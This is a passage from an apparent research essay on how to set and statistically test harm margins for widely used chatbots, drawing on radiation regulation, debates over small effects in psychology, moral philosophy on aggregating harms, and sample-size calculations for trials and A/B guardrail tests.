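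Subtracting benefits can raise the margin, but only if the measure of harm doesn't already subtract them. Suppose a chatbot causes 5,000 emergency admissions a year and prevents 4,000 by persuading users to see a doctor in time. The net harm is 1,000 admissions, which equals the limit. If researchers count only the admissions the chatbot causes, for example from incident reports, and the decision-maker allows the benefit to offset them, the margin for caused admissions is 5,000 / 365 billion, or about 14 in a billion. But a trial that compares users with non-users already measures the net effect, so raising its margin above 2.7 in a billion would count the benefit twice.

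Benefits of another kind, such as time saved at work, are harder to weigh against harm, because someone must decide how many saved hours would justify one hospital admission. The benefits may also go to people other than those who bear the potential harm, as the *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues* observes. Benefits to other users should therefore not loosen the individual limit. The NRC avoided the issue by refusing to consider whether a use of radioactive material had a net benefit to society, which it thought others should judge. Curtiss objected that the agency should be able to refuse an exemption however small the risk.

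The margin shrinks if several kinds of harm share one total. If the decision-maker divides 1,000 serious events equally among 10 kinds, each gets 100 events and a margin of 0.27 in a billion. With 100 kinds, as in the aviation calculation, the margin is 0.027 in a billion. Even if the shares are unequal, somebody has to decide what counts as a separate kind of harm. That choice can be as arbitrary as the assumption about aircraft failures.

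Researchers could instead count all serious events together and test the total against the whole limit. But a fall in medication errors might then hide an increase in suicides, much as the multi-agent scaffold in Gringras's study passed overall despite its losses on social bias. A combined limit would work better alongside a separate, smaller limit for the worst outcomes.

Companies also need to share one limit on total harm. If ten chatbot companies each had their own limit of 1,000 events, they could together cause 10,000, which is the problem Curtiss saw with exempting many uses of radioactive material. Separate limits would also be unfair to large companies. One company with a billion users would be allowed 1,000 events, while 100 companies with 10 million users each would be allowed 100,000 in total. The NRC anticipated a similar problem and said it would define each use broadly so that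 nobody could escape the controls by dividing up material.

A proposal in the Federal Register (1994) dealt with the problem more directly. It would have limited each person's radiation dose from all sources combined to 100 millirem a year, and normally limited any single source to a fraction of that. The simplest equivalent for chatbots is one limit on total harm for the whole industry, shared among companies in proportion to use. Every company would then have the same margin per conversation, equal to the total limit divided by the number of conversations on all chatbots, and could not loosen it by splitting its product in two.

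### Where a total could come from

The best-known figure for tolerable risk is a one in a million chance of death per year. The HSE treats risks below this level as "broadly acceptable". It compares the figure with the background risk of dying, about one in 100 per year averaged over a lifetime, and notes that many people accept similar or greater risks when they use gas and electricity or travel by air. For risks imposed on the public in the wider interest of society, it suggests an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 per year.

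An annual death risk of one in a million per person means 1,000 expected deaths a year among a billion users. A regulator who accepts the same risk for a factory with 10,000 neighbours accepts one expected death per century, so that approval does not show that 1,000 deaths a year are acceptable. The one-in-a-million figure can serve as a limit on the risk to each chatbot user, but the total number of deaths needs its own justification.

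Regulators' other figures give very different totals. The table shows what each would imply for a chatbot with a billion users and a billion conversations a day, if the decision-maker used it to set the total number of deaths to accept.

| Basis for the total | Deaths per year | Margin per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| HSE upper limit for the public, for every user | 100,000 | 270 in a billion |
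| HSE "broadly acceptable" risk, for every user | 1,000 | 2.7 in a billion |
| NRC collective limit for one use of radioactive material | 0.5 | 1.4 in a trillion |
| FAA fleet guideline for one fault, spread over 20 years | 0.15 | 0.4 in a trillion |

The largest margin is more than 600,000 times the smallest, partly because the figures serve different purposes. The NRC would not ask for more analysis below its limit, while the HSE normally treats a risk above its upper limit as unacceptable. Even so, anyone who wants a precedent for a particular margin can probably find one.

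Tolerable-risk figures have other problems. Stanley and colleagues emphasise that they cover all the hazards a person faces, so a single source should receive only a share of the tolerable risk. If a chatbot received a tenth of the HSE's one in a million, the total for a billion users would be 100 deaths a year. They also report the HSE's finding that companies generally give poor justifications for the targets they use in one common type of safety analysis. The HSE describes its figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense, and says that its limits rarely decide a case because public concern about the hazard often matters more.

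Comparing a harm with the background rate can also make almost any total look small. If a billion users would have 100 million emergency admissions a year without the chatbot, another 1,000 would be an increase of 0.001%. That percentage is little help in deciding whether those 1,000 people should have to suffer the harm, especially if the developer could easily have prevented it.

Radiation regulators normally require companies to keep doses as low as is reasonably achievable, even when they are already below the limit. The NRC's 1990 policy would have lifted this duty for exempted uses, but a similar duty makes sense for a chatbot that meets its margin. If a safeguard would prevent 500 of the 1,000 serious events that the limit allows, at a cost of $2,000 per event prevented, the developer should add it.

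## Whether tiny harms can be added up

Dividing a limit on total harm by the number of conversations treats the total as depending only on that number. This is correct if harm rises in proportion to use, so that a user's fortieth conversation of the week adds as much harm as the first. Otherwise, the same number of conversations can do very different amounts of harm depending on how they are spread among users.

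Suppose a year-long trial finds that people who have 10 conversations a week with a chatbot face an added 1 in 1,000 risk of depression. At least three dose-response curves fit this result:

- **Straight line:** every weekly conversation adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk.
- **Threshold:** the first 8 weekly conversations add nothing, and each one after that adds 5 in 10,000.
- **Saturating:** the first 2 weekly conversations add 5 in 10,000 each, and the rest add nothing.

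All three imply the same average harm in the trial, about 1.9 in a million per conversation. The table shows how many extra cases a year they predict for a chatbot with 2 billion conversations a week.

| Users | Straight line | Threshold | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, with 2 conversations a week each | 200,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 200 million, with 10 each | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
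| 50 million, with 40 each | 200,000 | 800,000 | 50,000 |

The curves agree in the middle row because those users behave like the people in the trial. Researchers can therefore avoid much of the problem by recruiting light and heavy users in the same proportions as the real population. They still need to know the curve to predict what happens when people use the chatbot more, or for longer than the trial lasted.

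The number of people harmed can rise roughly in proportion to the added strain even if every individual has a threshold. Suppose each person can bear a certain amount of strain before becoming depressed, and work, illness and other people have already used up some of it. Among a billion users, some will always be just short of their limit. A tiny extra strain will make a few of them depressed, and twice as much will make about twice as many depressed. But this assumes that the strain from one conversation lasts until the next begins.

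### The dispute over small effects in psychology

Psychologists disagree about whether effects that look tiny in an experiment become important in daily life. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, argue that they often do. Their main example comes from Robert Abelson, who calculated in 1985 how closely a baseball player's skill is related to success in a single turn at bat. The correlation is only 0.056, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. But a typical major league player bats about 550 times a season. If skill stays constant and luck is independent from one turn to the next, the correlation between skill and the average over n turns is

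R = √[ n r² / (1 + (n − 1) r²) ]

With r = 0.056 and n = 550, R is about 0.8.

Funder and Ozer think that much of social life works this way. If an agreeable student has 20 social encounters a day, and agreeableness helps slightly in each, she will have had 550 encounters in less than a month and should be more popular as a result. They also apply the argument across people. A political consultant choosing between two television adverts for 30 million viewers should care about a very small difference in how persuasive the adverts are.

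Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022), in *Small Effects*, draw on genetics to argue that complex traits have many causes, so any one cause probably has a small effect, and a field that demands large effects will reward exaggerated ones. They add that small effects can have substantial consequences at scale and over time, and recommend that researchers set a smallest effect size of interest in advance.

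Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, reply to Götz and colleagues that anyone who says an effect accumulates needs evidence, or at least a falsifiable argument. Götz and colleagues had cited the claim from implicit bias research that slight biases add up over many encounters. According to Primbs and colleagues, researchers in that field have neither demonstrated this nor explained how it would happen.

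Primbs and colleagues also object to a favourite example of a small effect that matters. The correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack is only 0.03, yet Funder and Ozer report that it meant 85 fewer attacks in a group of 10,845 people. Primbs and colleagues compare aspirin to a bulletproof vest, which has a huge effect on people who get shot but almost none on average, because most people are never shot. They add that psychologists usually study people whom they expect a treatment to help, so a small average effect in psychology may be small for everyone. Chatbot users seem closer to the vest wearers, since most are in no danger and a tiny average harm could result from severe harm to a few.

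The two sides disagree less about adding serious events across people. Primbs and colleagues say that an effect that saved hundreds of thousands of lives would not be small by any reasonable definition. They mainly doubt that an effect measured once will grow with repetition.

*Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* takes up this doubt with a statistical argument, concluding that Abelson's assumptions are unlikely to hold in psychology and that small departures from them make a large difference. For example, suppose a chatbot lowers everyone's mood by 0.02 SD each day. If a person's moods on different days were uncorrelated, the ups and downs would mostly cancel over 550 days. People's 550-day averages would then vary so little that the same drop would equal 0.47 SD of those averages. With a correlation of just 0.01 between days, the drop would equal 0.18 SD, and with a correlation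 of 0.3, only 0.04 SD.

In all three cases, mood falls by the same number of points. The effect grows in SD units only because the random variation around it shrinks. A decision-maker who wants to limit harm should look instead at whether the drop in points grows with each day of use, which cannot be determined from the baseball example.

*Not all effects are indispensable*, by Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, lists reasons why small effects might or might not add up. They might not because people get used to things and push back when they notice that someone is trying to influence them. Well-being also tends to return to its usual level after a change in circumstances. Some effects level off. In a 1969 experiment, people on a street were more likely to look up if a group was already staring at the sky, but groups of more than five had little additional influence. Effects can also cancel out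 between groups. When the United States tried marriage programmes at eight sites, the effects were positive at one site and negative at another, and the other six showed no effect.

Other mechanisms make effects larger. In an experiment with 61 million Facebook users, messages encouraging people to vote also affected whether their close friends voted. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) suggests several ways harm from chatbots could build up. An answer can seem more credible when a chatbot repeats it, and a chatbot with a memory can carry a mistaken assumption from one session to the next. Li, Jiang and Liu add that a later response can correct an earlier mistake. They present these as mechanisms to investigate, not as proof that repeated use is harmful.

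The best evidence on whether effects last comes from education. *On the mechanisms of intervention effect fade-out* (2026), a review of 42 studies, reports that the effects of preschool and school programmes typically fade. *Why Fadeout is (Probably) Worse Than We Think* (2026) argues that the usual method of combining such studies makes effects look more durable than they are. If the treated children happened to be unusually able, their scores will overstate the programme's effect both when it ends and a year later, and this error will look like a lasting benefit. It is unclear how far these findings apply to chatbots, since school programmes end but many people use a chatbot every day.

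An effect that fades can still have lasting consequences. Funder and Ozer imagine a person whose job leaves them tired and short-tempered every evening. They recover by morning, but the slightly higher chance of a quarrel with their spouse each evening could damage the marriage over two years. Similarly, a chatbot might lower a user's mood for only an hour, but if the user harms themselves during that hour, the injury remains.

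Anvari and colleagues found that 31 of the 48 articles citing Götz and colleagues did so to justify the importance of an effect, and that none of the 48 considered an argument against the importance of the effect it had observed. Anvari and colleagues want researchers to state which mechanisms they expect to increase an effect, which they expect to reduce it, and why one set should outweigh the other, so that others can test the claim. For chatbots, a good test would be to randomly assign people to different amounts of use, measure them repeatedly for months, and keep measuring after they stop. This would show how harm changes with the amount of use and how quickly it fades. To detect effects that spread between friends, researchers would have to randomly assign whole schools or towns.

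### Radiation and the warning against counting deaths

Radiation harms people in two ways, which depend on dose differently. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) explains in its 2007 recommendations that tissue damage generally occurs only above a threshold dose, because radiation has to kill or disable many cells before the injury appears. Cancer can begin with damage to the DNA of a single cell, so there may be no safe dose. For doses below about 100 millisieverts, ICRP assumes that cancer risk rises in direct proportion to dose, which is called the linear no-threshold model. One millisievert equals 100 millirem, the unit used in the American policy of 1990.

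Much of the evidence on radiation risk comes from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, and researchers have to extrapolate from their doses to much smaller ones. ICRP assumes that each unit of radiation is half as dangerous at low doses as at high doses, and calls this a broad judgement. An American committee preferred to divide the risk by 1.5. The French academies argued in 2005 that there is a practical threshold for cancer. ICRP's *Low-dose Extrapolation of Radiation-related Cancer Risk* (2005) examined whether anyone could establish a universal threshold, and ICRP later cited that review when it kept the linear model as a "prudent basis" for protection. ICRP doubts that anyone will obtain the data to verify the model.

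Suppose a billion people each receive 0.01 millisieverts, or 0.00001 sieverts. ICRP puts the risk of fatal cancer at about 5% per sievert, so the linear model predicts

1,000,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.05 = 500 deaths

ICRP says that calculating cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations "is not reasonable and should be avoided". This could mean that the true number of deaths is unknown, or that it is zero. ICRP's reasons support the first reading. It says that such calculations are biologically and statistically very uncertain, and that people tend to quote the results without the caveats. It also says that both the number of people exposed and their individual doses should be as low as reasonably achievable, and ICRP (2021) still recommends the collective dose as a tool for improving protection. ICRP calls these doses trivial but does not claim that they are harmless.

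The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, draws a related distinction in a safety report. Experts may be able to attribute an illness to radiation after a high or moderate exposure, but after a low exposure they can only infer a risk. Similarly, if a chatbot's users had 100 million emergency admissions in a year and the chatbot caused 1,000 of them, doctors probably couldn't tell which ones.

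In its 2007 recommendations, ICRP says that when the collective dose is small enough, the most likely number of extra illnesses is zero. With a risk of 5% per sievert, this applies to collective doses below 20 person-sieverts, where the expected number of deaths is less than one. If the expected number is 0.5, there is a 61% chance that nobody dies. The remark is about small collective doses, so it gives no reason to ignore small individual doses to a billion people.

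If doses below some level do no harm, a decision-maker can set the margin at that level however many people use the product. If it is uncertain whether such doses do harm, the number of users still matters. A decision-maker who thinks the linear model and a threshold are equally likely should expect 250 deaths in the example, which justifies a margin twice as large as the linear one. Even someone who gives the linear model only a 10% chance should expect 50. Uncertainty can also justify a stricter margin, because if harm levels off at high doses, light users suffer more harm than the linear model predicts.

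For chatbots, only the reading based on uncertainty is available, because nobody has found a level of use below which there is no harm. The linear calculation is therefore reasonable for setting a margin and comparing safeguards, but neither a company nor its critics should present the result as a count of victims. When doses vary widely, ICRP recommends dividing people into bands and reporting the number of people, the average dose and the uncertainty for each. A developer could do this for people who have 1, 10 and 100 conversations a week, which would show how much of the estimated total depends on the assumed curve.

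### Harms that nobody notices

Suppose researchers knew the curve exactly, and it showed that a chatbot lowers everyone's mood by an amount too small to feel. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a harm at all, and whether a billion such harms are worse than one.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a thousand torturers who each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference that any single turn makes, but ends up in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on every victim's machine. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

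Parfit thought that these "harmless torturers" were obviously still acting wrongly, and considered two explanations. Pain may worsen by an amount too small to notice, or an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He similarly argued that engineers should not ignore a one-in-a-million daily chance that a reactor part will cause a catastrophe, because with many such parts in many reactors, the risk will soon have been taken a million times.

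Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), argues that there are no imperceptible harms of this kind. If you asked a victim after every turn of the switch how much it hurt, the answer would be "not much" at the beginning and "terribly" at the end, so at least one turn must have changed the answer. A torturer who doesn't know which turn that will be takes a small chance of causing a noticeable harm. Kagan also gives the example of a butcher who orders 25 more chickens each time he sells 25. A customer who buys one chicken has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25, so the expected effect is one chicken. On this view, the average harm per conversation is a good measure of each conversation's expected harm.

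In *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), Julia Nefsky doubts both steps. "Terribly" is vague, and a victim who has to start using it at some point may do so at a setting that feels exactly like the one before. The expected harm also doesn't always equal the average. For example, a customer who knows that the butcher has just placed an order knows that one more purchase is unlikely to trigger the next one. In a later paper, Nefsky argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if it makes no difference by itself. If that is right, we can still condemn the total harm, but we can't assume that each conversation is responsible for an equal share.

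This disagreement matters less for a large developer than for a single torturer. A developer that releases a model to a billion people makes one decision that affects every conversation, so it resembles the torturer who turned the switch a thousand times on the same victim. The puzzle still applies when many companies each add a little harm. In that case, Parfit's idea that acts can be wrong as a set supports a limit on the companies' combined harm.

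However, Parfit's victims all end up in severe pain, whereas a chatbot that lowers a billion people's mood by 0.0001 SD may leave nobody much worse off. Parfit's case is a strong argument for adding up all the harms to one person, from every conversation and every company. Adding harms across different people requires a further argument, and contractualists reject the usual one.

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon says that people can object to a rule only because of what it does to individuals, so they can't combine many small complaints into a large one. Scanlon imagines a technician, Jones, who is getting painful electric shocks in a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing Jones would interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him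 however many people are watching, because no viewer's loss is nearly as bad as Jones's.

This view supports a limit per person. It protects a vulnerable user whom a chatbot seriously harms, even if a billion others find the product convenient, but gives little weight to a tiny drop in mood that everyone shares. Critics reply that many products could each impose a tiny, acceptable burden on everyone and together leave everyone with a heavy one. A limit on the total harm one person receives from all sources would address this problem without adding harms across people.

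Small risks of death are harder for contractualists. Some judge a rule by the risk each person faces beforehand. Everyone might then accept a one in a million risk of death from a useful chatbot, even though it would be expected to kill 1,000 of a billion users. Others consider the complaints of the people who actually die, which are far stronger than a complaint about a one in a million risk. But that approach threatens to forbid air travel and many other useful activities. If only the strongest single complaint counts, it also treats 1,000 deaths as no worse than one, so neither approach sets a limit on total deaths.

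Parfit's and Kagan's arguments fit a limit on total harm much better, because both philosophers treat small contributions as parts of a larger harm that matters. Alex Voorhoeve took an intermediate position in 2014, arguing that we may add up people's claims only if each is serious enough compared with the strongest competing claim. A decision-maker who accepted this could limit the total number of deaths or emergency admissions, but could not treat a billion unnoticeable dips in mood as equivalent to a death.

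The limit of 1,000 serious events a year is therefore easier to defend than the limit of 0.0001 SD on a shift in mood. Most of the people whom such a shift moves across the clinical cut-off would feel almost exactly as they did before. The mood limit would have a firmer basis if researchers showed that such a small shift causes episodes of depression in some people.

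## How large a study the margin requires

The two margins derived from limits on total harm were a shift in mood of 0.0001 SD per user per year and 2.7 serious events per billion conversations. To test a chatbot against either margin, researchers have to decide how many people to recruit. Suppose they accept a 2.5% chance of passing a chatbot whose harm equals the margin, as drug regulators do, and want a 90% chance of passing a chatbot that does no harm.

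A chatbot passes if the upper end of the 95% interval, d + 1.96 × SE, is at most δ. If the chatbot is harmless, d will be below 1.28 × SE in 90% of trials. The margin therefore has to be at least 1.96 + 1.28, or 3.24, standard errors wide. With n people in each group and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is √(2σ² / n), which gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 21 × σ² / δ²

Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, which researchers use to plan clinical trials, apply this formula to averages. For a rate, Sealed Envelope replaces σ² with the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. If a share p of people in both groups have the event, then

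n ≈ 21 × p(1 − p) / δ²

Both formulas divide by δ², so halving the margin quadruples the required sample size. In the hypothetical chatbot trial, where 5% of people would pass the depression threshold even without the chatbot, a margin of 10 extra cases per 1,000 requires about 10,000 people in each group, and a margin of 5 requires about 40,000.

Ruling out a harm takes no more people than detecting one of the same size. For averages, *Superiority and non-inferiority* points out that the formula is the same as for an ordinary trial designed to detect a difference of δ. But this assumes that the chatbot does no harm at all, which is generous. *Through the looking glass* notes that a trial can be considerably smaller if the new product is slightly better than the old. A trial must be larger if the chatbot is slightly worse. If its true harm is half the margin, the trial needs four times as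 many people, because only half the margin is left to absorb chance.

The table applies the first formula to a range of margins. The last column shows how many more people in a billion would cross a clinical cut-off that 5% already exceed, if everyone's score moved by the full margin.

| Margin | Users in each group | Extra people above the cut-off, per billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 2,100 | 11 million |
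| 0.05 SD | 8,400 | 5.4 million |
| 0.01 SD | 210,000 | 1 million |
| 0.001 SD | 21 million | 100,000 |
| 0.0001 SD | 2.1 billion | 10,000 |

A trial with the last margin would need about half of everyone alive, and half of those people would have to go without the chatbot for a year. The trial would have to be even larger if it counted the people above the cut-off instead of comparing average scores. The limit of 10,000 extra people per billion is a risk difference of 1 in 100,000, and with a background rate of 5%, each group would need 10 billion people.

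Clinical researchers usually set margins at the top of this table or above it. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* converted the margins of 30 trials into SD units. The median margin was 0.35 SD, which requires about 170 people per group, and the smallest was 0.13 SD, which requires about 1,200.

### Rare events, with and without a background rate

A serious harm would be much easier to rule out if it never happened without the chatbot and researchers recognised every case, because they would then need no comparison group. If each conversation carries a risk q of the harm, the probability that it occurs in none of n conversations is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × q is about 3. After n conversations without a case, researchers can therefore rule out a risk above 3/n with a 5% error rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

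For a margin of 2.7 in a billion, this takes 1.1 billion conversations. With an error rate of 2.5%, the 3 becomes 3.7 and the number of conversations rises to 1.35 billion, which is less than two days of use for a chatbot with a billion conversations a day. A chatbot whose true risk was a tenth of the margin would still have a 31% chance of failing because of at least one event.

Tests of AI models before release are far smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with no harmful answers to 520 prompts could still give one to about 1 prompt in 174. With no harmful answers to 2,100 prompts, the largest set it reviewed, the upper limit is 1 in 701. If a model's true rate is 1 in 1,000, the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests, will produce no harmful answers 73% of the time.

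Most serious harms also happen to people who never use a chatbot. Suppose one conversation in a million would be followed by an emergency admission anyway. Each group then needs

n ≈ 21 × 10⁻⁶ / (2.74 × 10⁻⁹)² ≈ 2.8 × 10¹²

or 2.8 trillion conversations, about 2,000 times as many as without the background rate. Each group would have about 2.8 million admissions by coincidence. A chatbot exactly at the margin would add about 7,700, while chance alone would typically move the difference between the groups by about 2,400. To collect that many conversations in a year, each group would need 7.7 billion people talking to the chatbot, or to its comparator, every day.

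Even a background rate of one in a million is optimistic for emergency admissions. If a billion people have 100 million admissions a year, about one person in a million is admitted in any five minutes, so a study would have that rate only if it counted admissions within five minutes of a conversation. A study that counted every admission in the 24 hours after a conversation would have a background rate of about 1 in 3,650, and would need about 770 trillion conversations in each group.

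The required number rises in proportion to the background rate, so defining the event narrowly reduces it. If doctors could read each conversation and discard 99% of the coincidental admissions, the required number would fall from 2.8 trillion to 28 billion. But they would also have to keep every admission that the chatbot caused. This might be possible when a user has taken a dose that the chatbot recommended. It is harder to see how they could do it for a suicide after months of conversations.

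### Many conversations with the same person

These totals treat every conversation as independent. Conversations with the same person usually aren't, because that person's mood, health and habits influence all of them. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains the standard correction, called the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

b is the number of observations from each group of similar individuals, and ρ is the correlation between two observations from the same group. Researchers multiply the sample size they would need for unrelated observations by the design effect, D. In one of Stevenson's examples, an aid project is checking how many households still use the stoves it gave out. Each village has 75 households, and ρ is 0.2 because neighbours tend to behave alike. D is therefore 15.8, so the project has to visit 7,200 households in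 96 villages, whereas about 460 unrelated households would have been enough.

The same formula applies when answers are grouped by user instead of by village. Each user in the invented trial has 84 conversations. Suppose researchers ask about mood after every one, and any two answers from the same user have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 83 × 0.3, or 25.9, so 84 answers from one user give about as much information as 3.2 answers from different users. Asking more often hardly helps, because answers from one user can never give as much information as more than 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, answers from different users.

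When events are rare, a sample may contain too few of the people at risk. Suppose one user in a million is vulnerable, and each conversation gives such a user a 1 in 100 chance of an event that never happens otherwise. The average risk is 10 in a billion per conversation, almost four times the margin. In a billion conversations with a billion different people, researchers should expect about 10 events and would almost certainly see at least one. If the billion conversations came from a million people with 1,000 each, there would be a 37% chance that none of them was vulnerable, in which case the chatbot would pass the rule of three.

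### Two precedents from the internet industry

Internet companies have run some of the largest experiments on human behaviour. In January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds for a week. It hid some posts with positive words from one group, some posts with negative words from another, and posts chosen at random from two comparison groups. Each group had about 155,000 people. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per 1,000, a difference of 0.02 SD. They also wrote about four more negative words per 10,000.

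Kramer and his co-authors report that second effect as 0.001 SD. This looks like a slip, because their test statistic of 2.71 implies about 0.01 SD with groups of that size. They argued that even 0.001 SD was not negligible at Facebook's scale, because it would mean hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions in status updates every day. The argument from scale is reasonable, but the total is a count of words, and a sad word in a status update may not mean that anyone is worse off. The experiment was also too small to rule out very small effects. By the formula, groups of 155,000 are large enough for a margin of about 0.012 SD, which is more than 100 times the margin for mood.

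Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's data collection for the experiment may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. A trial of billions of chatbot users would face the same objection. If researchers asked for consent, the people who agreed might differ from those who refused.

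Advertisers have a strong financial reason to measure small effects, but they struggle to do so because individual purchases vary so much. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online experiments by large American retailers and financial firms, most of which reached hundreds of thousands of people or more. In a typical campaign, customers spent $7 on average, with an SD of $75, and the adverts cost 14 cents per person.

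If half of each sale is profit, the adverts break even when they raise sales by 28 cents per person and earn a 10% return at about 31 cents. To tell these apart, the retailer must detect a difference of 2.8 cents, or 0.0004 SD, which by the formula takes about 150 million people in each group. Lewis and Rao calculate that the median retail experiment would have to be 61 times larger to distinguish a 10% return from none. Only 3 of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from none. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), concludes that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks.

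Comparing existing records of people who do and don't use a chatbot might avoid these costs, but Lewis and Rao warn that such comparisons are less reliable when effects are small, because slight differences between the groups can hide the effect. Suppose the people who choose to use a chatbot would have had a depression rate of 5.05% without it, compared with 5% for everyone else. That gap is 50 times the limit of 1 in 100,000, and collecting more records would measure it more precisely without removing it.

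### Guardrail metrics

Technology companies already run non-inferiority tests on their own products. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify decides whether to release a change to its music app. Spotify gives the change to a random group of users and compares them with users of the existing version. For example, a success metric might be minutes of music played, which the change is meant to increase, and a guardrail metric might be podcast listening, which must not fall by more than a set margin. Spotify recommends a release only if at least one success metric improves, every guardrail metric passes, no metric gets significantly worse, and the experiment was sound.

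As with TOST, each test can keep its usual error rate because the change has to pass all of them. But with more guardrails, a harmless change is more likely to fail at least one by chance. With ten independent guardrails and 90% power for each, it would pass all ten only 35% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by raising the power of each test. To guarantee 90% power overall, each of the ten needs 99% power, which takes about 75% more users. A developer who tested ten kinds of harm separately, each with a margin of 0.0001 SD, would need 3.7 billion people in each group.

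Companies choose their margins more freely than drug regulators do. In an example from Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Margin?*, a team tolerates up to 50 milliseconds of extra delay when the app starts. Spotify advises teams to choose a margin small enough to reflect the harm they would tolerate but large enough to test with the users they have. Stitch Fix's *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?* (2019) similarly recommends combining statistical reasoning with judgement. The EMA rejects margins chosen because they are feasible. Its rule is the better one for a chatbot's effect on depression, where too loose a margin could allow more serious harm than a fraction of a second's extra wait.

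Spotify also suggests that teams that have never set margins start with an ordinary test for harm, although it acknowledges that such a test can't confirm that a change is harmless.

Even the largest companies run short of users for their experiments. According to Spotify's *Beyond Winning*, more than 58 teams ran 520 experiments in one year on the home screen of its mobile app, and Spotify constantly struggles to test more ideas with higher precision. The company counts a neutral result as informative only if the experiment had enough power for every metric. If Spotify had put all 696 million users it had at the time into one experiment, half in each group, it could have used a margin as small as about 0.00025 SD, which is still more than twice the margin for mood.

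Guardrail tests suit a developer that is replacing one model with another, because the company can assign versions at random and every user keeps a working chatbot. These tests don't compare having the chatbot with having no chatbot.

### What could make the study smaller

Researchers can cut the numbers without weakening the margin, but each method depends on something that they would have to check.

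The safest way to shrink the sample is to measure everyone's mood before the trial and adjust for it. If the first score has a correlation of r with the last, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.7 cuts 2.1 billion to about 1.1 billion, and even 0.95 leaves about 200 million. If the first score predicts the last less well than the researchers expected, the interval will just be wider. Lewis and Rao adjusted their estimates for past purchases and other information, and most of their experiments were still too noisy. Adjustment usually helps even less with rare events, because earlier data seldom predict who will have one.

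Researchers can get a larger reduction by switching each user at random between two versions of a chatbot and comparing that user's conversations with each other, which cancels out differences between people. But the effect of one conversation has to disappear before the next begins, so this design could miss emotional dependence and other effects that build up.

Pooling a hundred trials, each with 20,000 people per group, would support a margin of 0.003 SD. To combine them into one estimate for a particular chatbot, researchers have to assume that different models, users and comparators give similar effects, or know how they differ. They also have to assume that the trials don't share a bias. If unhappy users tend to drop out, and this hides 0.001 SD of harm in every trial, the pooled estimate will also miss 0.001 SD, which is ten times the margin for mood.

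Studying heavy use is more powerful. If harm rises in proportion to use, people who have 20 conversations a day should show 20 times the effect of people who have one. Researchers can then use a margin of 0.002 SD instead of 0.0001, which reduces the required number of participants by a factor of 400, to about 5 million in each group. In the advertising experiments, when one retailer raised its spending from 11 cents per person in its first campaign to 39 cents in its second, the uncertainty about its return fell from 57 percentage points to 15.

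But Lewis and Rao also found that uncertainty grows as spending approaches zero, so advertisers can't determine the whole curve. Researchers who study heavy users must similarly assume the effect on light users, as radiation scientists do for low doses. If harm follows the saturating curve, assuming a straight line will underestimate the harm from light use.

For serious events, the most promising approach is to study the conversations where harm is likely. If health conversations cause all the harm, as in the earlier example, the margin for them is 2.7 in a million. Suppose one in 10,000 of them would be followed by an admission anyway, which is 100 times the background rate used before. Each group would still need about 280 million conversations, compared with 2.8 trillion in a study of all conversations.

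Studying high-risk conversations works because the extra harm is concentrated in them. A high background rate by itself makes an absolute margin harder to test. Recruiting sicker patients helped the diabetes trials only because the FDA's limit was a ratio. Researchers who use a high-risk group to draw conclusions about everyone also need to know how much riskier the chatbot is for that group. Stevenson lists the relative risk and population share of each group among the figures veterinarians need when they look for disease mainly in high-risk animals. If half of a chatbot's harm came from conversations about relationships, a study of health conversations would miss that half.

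### Testing the model instead of its users

Developers can avoid most of these numbers by measuring what a model does instead of what happens to people. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. One language model played the user, and another judged whether the chatbot had shown particular good or bad behaviours. The tested models avoided the harmful behaviours in 53.1% of evaluations.

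As with Gringras's benchmarks, the risk to users depends on how often such behaviour hurts someone. Suppose one harmful answer in 10,000 causes a serious event. The margin of 2.7 events per billion conversations then allows 27 harmful answers per million, and about 135,000 test conversations without a harmful answer would rule out that rate. A developer could run such a test, but if one harmful answer in 100 causes an event, the test needs 13.5 million conversations. The test conversations must also resemble real ones, including those with the most vulnerable users.

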